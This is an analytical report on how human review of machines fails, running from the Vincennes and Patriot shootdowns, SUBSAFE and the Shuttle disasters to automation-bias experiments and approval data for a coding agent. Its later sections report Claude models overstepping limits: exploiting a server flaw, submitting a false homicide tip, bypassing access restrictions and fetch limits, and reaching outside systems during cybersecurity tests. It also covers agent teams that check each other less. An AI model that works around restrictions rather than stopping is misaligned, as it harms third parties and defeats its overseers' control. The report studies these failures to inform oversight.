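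Competitive pressure in this case came from an armed enemy. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The *Vincennes* also left for the Gulf early and missed two exercises that ships usually completed first. Investigators still rated its training satisfactory, and their findings do not show that the exercises would have prevented the mistake. The crew's recent experience may have mattered more. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners, although nearly 1,800 commercial flights passed through a single control center in the region in one week.

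The government announced new displays and psychological screening for Aegis operators, and nobody faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The Patriot software had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the misclassification as a cause, along with the Tornado's transponder, which had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq posed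 a much narrower threat, and the Tornado met them as it descended toward its airfield.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the battery was in a mode that required human approval, and the crew gave it. They followed the rules for self-defense, but if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They also had little to check the software against, because the battery had gone to war before some of its safeguards arrived. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF check.

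Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before a missile could fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But its batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

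CNAS (2026) describes humans as "in the loop" for both shootdowns. That is true of the F/A-18 only in a weak sense, since the officer who gave the order that released the missile did not realize it would do so. The added check failed because it depended on someone in one place remembering which mode a machine elsewhere was in. Perrow's theory of accidents in complex, fast-moving systems fits this shootdown better than it fits the first.

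In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticized training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment, and considered the weapon too lethal for crews with so little preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had weakened.

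Such trust would have been reasonable in a heavy missile attack. But Patriot had nine enemy missiles to engage during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%. When enemies are scarce, a system that rarely mistakes a friend for an enemy can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms. Crews who had practiced mainly on real threats would not have learned this.

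The Army had plenty of warning. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defense, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

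The Army used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi missiles because ballistic missiles move too fast for a person to manage each step. The missile threat does not explain why the Army gave operators less training and used less experienced crews after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley blames complacency after Patriot's apparent success in that war. This resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, since Hawley had heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but none had ended in a shootdown.

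*Machine Failing* again traces the problem to a development process in which soldiers could try the system only when it was too late to change the design. This process also produced failures of the opposite kind. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software lost precision after running for a long time without a restart. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to leave the computer on that long.

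### Comparing the Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar levels of automation, but the Army taught its operators to trust the machine while the Navy taught its operators to rely on themselves. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might well be malfunctioning.

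The comparison is useful, but it rests on only one famous failure in each service. The 1991 manual came out after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it isn't evidence of how the Navy trained its crews beforehand. The two systems also have different jobs. Still, the accidents show that more human control is an incomplete remedy, because the *Vincennes* crew needed to pay more attention to the machine and the Patriot crews less. Laboratory experiments can separate these two errors better than accidents can.

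The strongest correction to Patriot came from outside the Army. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot faced no more ballistic missiles during the campaign, so the rule was never tested against them. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added confusing cases to its training but had not made the training much longer, and crews in tests still made similar mistakes.

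Hawley wants Patriot units to resemble what researchers call high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. One of his examples is the nuclear submarine force, which adopted its strictest rules after its own disaster.

### Thresher and the SUBSAFE program

USS *Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving submarines that the Navy built to hunt Soviet ones. On 10 April 1963, during a test dive off Cape Cod, it sank with all 129 people on board. The court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. Seawater would have shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air lines probably froze and blocked them. Some later analysts argue from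 acoustic recordings that an electrical failure came before any major flooding.

The Navy had evidence of weak pipe joints before *Thresher*'s final dive. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that the submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers examined 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the inspections did not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of all the joints would have been substandard. The Navy had put the schedule ahead of the inspection, and nobody was responsible for stopping the ship when the results came in.

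In December 1963 the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program with a deliberately narrow purpose: to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure that it can surface if water gets in. SUBSAFE doesn't cover weapons, the reactor or ordinary workplace injuries. Its main rules work as follows:

- Before a submarine's sea trials, the Navy has to certify its design, materials, construction and testing.
- Certification requires what the program calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of measurements, tests or observations that somebody else can verify. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound does not count.
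- Anyone who opens a certified system for repair has to document what they removed, how they restored it and how they tested it.
- Certification lasts only as long as the crew and shipyards keep up a schedule of inspections. If they fall behind, the Navy can restrict how deep the submarine may dive.

The program divides authority among three offices. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager may choose only among those. A safety and quality office checks that everyone has complied. If a part doesn't meet the specification, the manager can't approve the exception alone. Auditors examine each submarine before certification and visit the shipyards and contractors between these examinations. Their teams include people from other yards, who know where colleagues are likely to cut corners.

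By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people on board and lacked full SUBSAFE certification. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the submarine surfaced.

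The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. A fairer baseline is the three submarines the Navy lost in the roughly 18 years between the end of the Second World War and 1963. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. But the fleet has shrunk, and the two postwar losses before *Thresher* followed a battery explosion and a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE was mainly designed to prevent. The program probably accounts for much of the improvement, along with nuclear power and better training.

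The *Scorpion* is the closest thing to a test of SUBSAFE under competitive pressure. In the mid-1960s the Navy wanted its attack submarines at sea watching the Soviet fleet, but they were spending about 40% of their time out of service. In 1966, three years after the loss of the *Thresher*, the chief of naval operations therefore approved a shorter overhaul for the *Scorpion* and allowed the Navy to put off some of its SUBSAFE work. The submarine sailed with a limit on its diving depth instead. Investigators never established why it sank, so it is unknown whether the missing work would have saved it.

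Audits can also miss deliberate fraud. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. A coworker eventually noticed altered records. The false results had made SUBSAFE's requirement for written evidence seem more effective than it was.

### Naval Reactors and the K-19

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor program, now called Naval Reactors, from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so a fleet commander who wanted a reactor sooner could not simply order him to approve it. When the Navy passed him over for promotion in the early 1950s, Congress intervened to keep him. His office controlled reactors from design to disposal. He personally interviewed officers who wanted to work with the reactors, kept his own representatives in the shipyards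 and had captains report problems directly to him. A 1982 presidential order, which Congress later wrote into law, gave his successors eight-year terms and the same dual role.

An office that protects very well against one danger can make another worse. The Navy has never had a reactor accident, but its strict reactor rules may have contributed to the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Standard procedure after a reactor shutdown cut off the steam that could have kept the propeller turning for a while, and restarting the reactor took too long. Rickover's office later shortened the restart.

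The Soviet Union hurried the submarine K-19 into service in 1960 and 1961 to match the first American submarines with nuclear missiles. On 4 July 1961, in the North Atlantic, one of its reactors lost its coolant. According to its captain, Nikolai Zateyev, the builders had not installed a backup cooling system. Crew members went into the reactor compartment and welded one together from spare pipe. They prevented a worse accident, but eight of them died of radiation within about three weeks. The navy replaced the reactors and sent the submarine back to sea, where a fire in 1972 killed 28 more people.

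The United States was rushing too. To save time, it built its first missile submarine, USS *George Washington*, by cutting apart an attack submarine already under construction and adding a section for missiles. Both countries were under strong competitive pressure, but only the American program had a reactor office that could refuse. This suggests that an independent owner is valuable, though the two countries also differed in wealth, industrial quality and openness. Most of what we know about the K-19 accident comes from memoirs published decades later, because the Soviet government kept it secret.

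### Challenger

NASA had promised that the Space Shuttle would make spaceflight routine. The agency flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellite launches.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged them on several flights, and in July 1985 NASA made the problem a launch constraint, so the Shuttle could not fly until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it before every flight that followed.

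On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly, and wanted to wait until the joints were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, objected and asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked to confer privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The managers approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Mulloy and his colleagues did not tell the senior officials who made the final decision about the dispute. One of the boosters failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

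The presidential commission that investigated the disaster, led by William Rogers, concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also showed that the engineers could have made a stronger case by including flights without O-ring damage in their charts. They had charted only the flights with damage, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. When the commission added the other flights, the link to cold was obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

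The waivers fit Vaughan's theory of normalization, but they would also fit managers knowingly risking lives. The teleconference is harder to explain as habit alone, because the engineers explicitly opposed the launch. Normalization helps explain why their objection didn't stop it, since NASA's managers expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove that it was safe.

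### Columbia and the Navy's example

Schedule pressure had returned by 2002. NASA had a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch a major section of the International Space Station, and some managers had a screen saver that counted down to it. After years of overspending on the station, NASA was trying to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan, and no foreign rival was involved.

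On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. The Shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers had come to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times during the flight to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests. The wing failed during reentry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

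The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors. It found that both NASA and SUBSAFE had clear requirements, but NASA waived its own more easily. The Shuttle program controlled the engineers and safety staff who were supposed to check it, whereas SUBSAFE's checkers worked outside the program they were checking. Naval Reactors encouraged dissent, and when nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers were supposed to look for objections themselves. Naval Reactors had also used the *Challenger* disaster to train more than 5,000 of its own people.

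The board told NASA to create an independent technical authority that would own the Shuttle's requirements and decide on every waiver, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA had already strengthened its safety office once, after *Challenger*, but it cut its safety workforce in the 1990s and let the program regain control. After *Columbia* it set up a technical authority, and the Shuttle flew another 22 missions without a fatal accident before it retired in 2011. Since only two of the previous 113 flights had ended in disaster, 22 safe flights are weak evidence that the reform worked.

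### What inquiries leave out

Investigators work backward from a disaster, so they find the warnings that people ignored but not similar warnings that no disaster followed. Nobody investigated the thousands of Aegis and Patriot watches on which an operator correctly overruled the machine or correctly let it fire. The Columbia board chose the Navy programs because of their good records, so it would have left out an organization with the same rules and worse luck.

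*Machine Failing* notes that military operators usually staff accident investigation boards and prefer not to implicate the senior officials who bought the system. The official report on the *Vincennes* mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. Such inquiries will tend to overstate the human reviewer's part in a failure.

SUBSAFE has never been tested in a major naval war. Nearly all its delays happen in the shipyard, where an admiral can usually accept them. If the Navy were losing submarines to an enemy every month, a captain might reasonably prefer an uncertified boat to none, and the *Scorpion* case suggests that the Navy's leaders would listen. *Machine Failing* similarly notes that research on high-reliability organizations has often studied military work outside combat, where safety was protected from competing goals.

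| Safeguard | Who owned it? | Could the users waive it? | Did it cost speed? | If it lapsed, what restored it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain's review on *Vincennes* | The Navy; the regional command set the rules | Not formally, but they could approve without checking | Yes, with minutes to spare at most | New displays and screening after the inquiry |
| Operator's review of Patriot | The Army, then the Air Force | In effect, by using automatic mode | Yes, with about a minute to decide | Two shootdowns; training improved only in part |
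| SUBSAFE | Technical and safety offices outside each program | Crews and program managers could not; the head of the Navy did once | Months in the shipyard, almost nothing at sea | Created after *Thresher*; still in force |
| Naval Reactors' approval | A director with both Navy and civilian authority | No | Time in design and training | Has not lapsed |
| Reactor safety on K-19 | The Soviet navy and its builders | Yes | Yes, before entry into service | Repairs after the accident, but no known independent check |
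| O-ring constraint on *Challenger* | The booster project at NASA | Yes, before each flight | Yes, it would have stopped launches | A presidential inquiry and a new joint design |
| Ban on shedding foam on *Columbia* | The Shuttle program | Yes | Yes, repairs would have delayed flights | An outside board and a separate technical authority |

SUBSAFE has lasted for more than 60 years, even though it causes more delay than a captain's final check of a radar track. This fits Sagan's view that control of a safeguard matters more than the delay it causes. Timing probably matters too, because SUBSAFE requires its evidence before a submarine sails, when a refusal leads to delay and expense. The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews had to make their checks when holding fire might have got them killed.

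An armed force could certify AI agents in the same way, with an outside office that demands test records before a unit may use one. SUBSAFE's rule on repairs, which requires new evidence after any change to a certified system, would be harder to apply. A submarine's hull and pipes change little between overhauls, but the AI models that the Pentagon uses change every few months, as *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out. Each update would reopen the certification and give an impatient commander another chance to ask for a waiver.

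## Experiments and usage data on people who review machine decisions

Experiments and usage data both show that people with the power to reject a machine's work often approve it without much checking, but how often depends heavily on the task. Accident investigators learn about human review only after it has failed, whereas experimenters can plant errors, count how many of them reviewers catch, and compare reviewers who differ in training or in what they know about the machine. Companies that sell AI agents also have records of how ordinary users approve what the agents do.

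### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as a Patriot crew did in 2003, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. An officer who rejected every target a machine proposed would show no automation bias but would still be a bad reviewer, so an experiment should count errors from trusting the machine too little as well as too much.

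How much a person should defer also depends on the machine. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick when taking off from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer does the job better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The example favors the machine, because catapult launches vary much less than airstrikes do.

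### The aircraft experiment

Most experiments on automation bias have used small American samples and civilian tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which a journal published in 2024, instead tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practiced five times with no time limit and found out each time whether they were right.
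2. They then classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
3. After most answers, a suggestion came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. In fact, they chose at random whether the suggestion was right.
4. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

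Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds that included a suggestion. When the suggestion came from AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The estimate for the most knowledgeable and experienced people is uncertain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

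Changing an answer is also not the same as automation bias, since the advice was right about half the time. Participants had classified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often a competent reviewer approves a mistake.

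The experiment also can't isolate the effect of time pressure, despite its short deadlines. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to take the AI's suggestion in the harder rounds. But difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last, so haste might account for all of the increase or hardly any.

### West Point cadets

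In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many US Army officers, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible for a careful person to confirm the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

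Both figures look low because they include the rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. These higher figures are better estimates of how often a reviewer will let an error through.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of practice aircraft compared with 52% for the civilians, and someone who can recognize an aircraft needs advice less. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this advantage, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the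 test in 2022, when people had less experience with AI tools.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%), and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce algorithm aversion. This result is doubtful because the calculation seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, where keeping that answer did not mean rejecting advice. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds. Half were easier ones, and AI gave the advice in about 44% of those, or roughly 519 rounds. The calculation used 516, almost the same number.

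### What seems to help reviewers

Training has produced the most encouraging result of the remedies, but the ten-point gap between cadets and civilians is only a rough upper estimate of its effect, because the gap also reflects every other difference between the two groups. A proper test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of officers, then have the whole group review machine decisions that contain planted errors.

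Another proposed remedy is to make reviewers decide for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Every participant in both aircraft experiments did this, so the error rates of 8% and 18% occurred with the remedy in place. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how much the remedy helped. An officer who reviews an agent's draft plan normally starts from the draft, and may do worse than the participants did.

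Telling people how reliable the machine is changes their behavior. Describing the AI as extensively tested made the general public about 1.7 points more likely to switch. Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. An army should want its officers to respond this way, provided the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy. A brigade that received a planning agent under a waiver would have to tell its reviewers that testing was unfinished, and a commander who had argued for the waiver might be reluctant to do so.

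A machine's good record can make its reviewers careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, so fewer may get through review. But reviewers will miss a larger share of the mistakes it does make, so an agency that improves its agent shouldn't assume that its human check is as strong as before.

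Explaining a machine's output to the people reviewing it is not a dependable fix either. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best explanation designs push people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Language models make this problem harder because they produce fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes January 2026 research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

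### How users approve an agent's actions

Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and until August 2026 it asked the user's permission before each action by default. This put a human in the loop, and Anthropic could see how the human responded.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted more often during complex tasks.

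These users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The rise in interruptions suggests that many of them were still watching, which is better than approving mechanically. But some interruptions may have corrected misunderstandings about what the user wanted that had nothing to do with safety, and the figures don't show how many dangerous actions went ahead while nobody was looking. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, points out that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit them. The figures for experienced users also presumably leave out people who disliked the agent and stopped using it long before their 750th session.

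Later figures give a worse impression of users who kept manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action. That rate isn't alarming in itself, because most requests were probably harmless. But by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

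The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, while they are thinking about the task, whereas a permission request interrupts the work, concerns a single technical command and looks like the dozens before it. The 39% figure shows that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because users may often reject a plan when they would prefer a different design.

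### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also paid for an experiment that measured how many dangerous actions people catch. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

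Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A separate AI classifier that blocks actions it judges too risky stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

Adding human review to the automated check would have stopped few additional commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. Human review might add more if people saw only the few cases that the classifier found doubtful, because they would be less tired and more suspicious, but the experiment didn't test this.

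Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent, and it reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. The testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't destroy their own files, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic's data from real use show a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

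On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Manual approval fits the four questions from the historical cases quite well. Anthropic owned the safeguard, but every user could waive it unless an employer had locked the setting. Each approval took time. Many users had already reduced approval to a formality or turned it off when Anthropic replaced it with an automated check instead of trying to restore it. Users' impatience explains most of this without any competition, although a company whose competitors also sell coding agents has good reason to remove interruptions.

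### Actions that went unnoticed

Monitoring after the event is supposed to catch what a reviewer misses. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

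- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the submission.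 The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

Anthropic describes the real-world effects of all these cases as minimal, and the police account supports this for the Philadelphia tip, but there a spam filter at the receiving end prevented any harm. In most of the cases, Anthropic says, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An office that relies on its agent to stop and ask when it meets an obstacle would be relying on the behavior that failed in those cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company responded by changing its training and cutting off web access in all its internal tests.

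An earlier and more serious set of incidents shows why such problems can take months to find. Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly connected a supposed simulation to the open internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some tests that also had internet access. The company didn't discover a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million it flagged, but found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

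Human reviewers could not read 9.2 million transcripts, so an organization with many agents will have to let AI do most of the monitoring. The organization also has to know which of its agents can reach the outside world. Anthropic was wrong about that for months, even though it built the models and keeps extensive logs. A government office that buys an agent from a contractor may not have the logs.

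### Teams of agents that check less

If people can't keep up, agents could check one another instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running on the same model. In the main task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

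The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or on one task, was therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies would behave on another task.

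Reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap, whether each programmer had its own reviewer, the programmers reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look specifically for safety problems did not fix this, nor did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped more often. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

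Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in human bystanders since the 1960s. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, a single agent outscored a team by about 24 points on the sepsis task, but by only about 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. This is good evidence but not conclusive, since the behaviors could themselves be symptoms of another cause, and they explained much less of the gap on the news task. The researchers also treat the single agent's choice as the standard, but it is debatable whether the team made a mistake, because the goals conflicted and its software saved money.

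The result resembles the loss of the *Thresher*, when nobody was responsible for acting on the bad inspection results. Unlike the SUBSAFE offices that the Navy set up afterwards, the safety lead in the experiment belonged to the team it checked. It also faced no rival or deadline, and all the models came from one company.

### Targeting cells and benefits offices

None of these experiments varied competitive pressure, so they can't show how much a rival worsens human review, but they show that review can become very weak even without a rival. If officers in a war approve nearly everything a machine proposes, competitive pressure may explain little of it. Showing that such pressure played a part would require other evidence, such as an order to approve targets faster.

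A targeting cell, the group of officers and analysts who select and approve targets, deals with a similar subject to the aircraft experiment and works under similar time pressure. But participants in the experiment could check the AI's suggestion against a picture. An analyst who receives a building's coordinates and a probability may have nothing independent to check them against, and even a well-trained officer could then miss far more than 8% of the errors. However, some research finds that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, and a decision to kill carries higher stakes than a survey. That caution may have less effect as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Defense One that demand for new targets grows after about two weeks of fighting, when the prepared list runs out. The official also suggested that the urgency of deploying language models might be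 why the Pentagon had not set up monitoring of their effects on users.

The coding data are closer to the work of a benefits office, where a clerk reviews many similar drafts, nearly all of them acceptable. The clerk can open the file or telephone the claimant, and has no seven-second limit unless a quota imposes one. But a clerk loses nothing by approving a wrong refusal, and so has less reason to be careful than a programmer, who may lose their own work by approving a bad command. Appeals correct some wrong refusals, but only for people who know how to appeal. The automated check's 89% success rate probably doesn't carry over to benefits decisions. Deleting a database looks dangerous to anyone who recognizes the command, but whether a refusal of disability benefit is wrong may depend on one sentence in a doctor's letter.

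Either organization could test its own reviewers at little cost by copying the vendor's method. A supervisor would mix a few recommendations known to be wrong into the normal flow, with a safeguard to keep them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers reject. Repeating the test early and late in a shift, and before and after an order to work faster, would also provide the evidence about pressure that the experiments lack.

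## Reports from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armies have used AI to propose targets in Gaza and Iran and to steer drones in Ukraine. Officially, a person decides what to strike in each of these wars. Researchers cannot test a working targeting cell by planting errors in it and publishing the results, so outsiders depend on officers who talk to reporters, statements by governments and manufacturers, and inquiries into strikes that went wrong.

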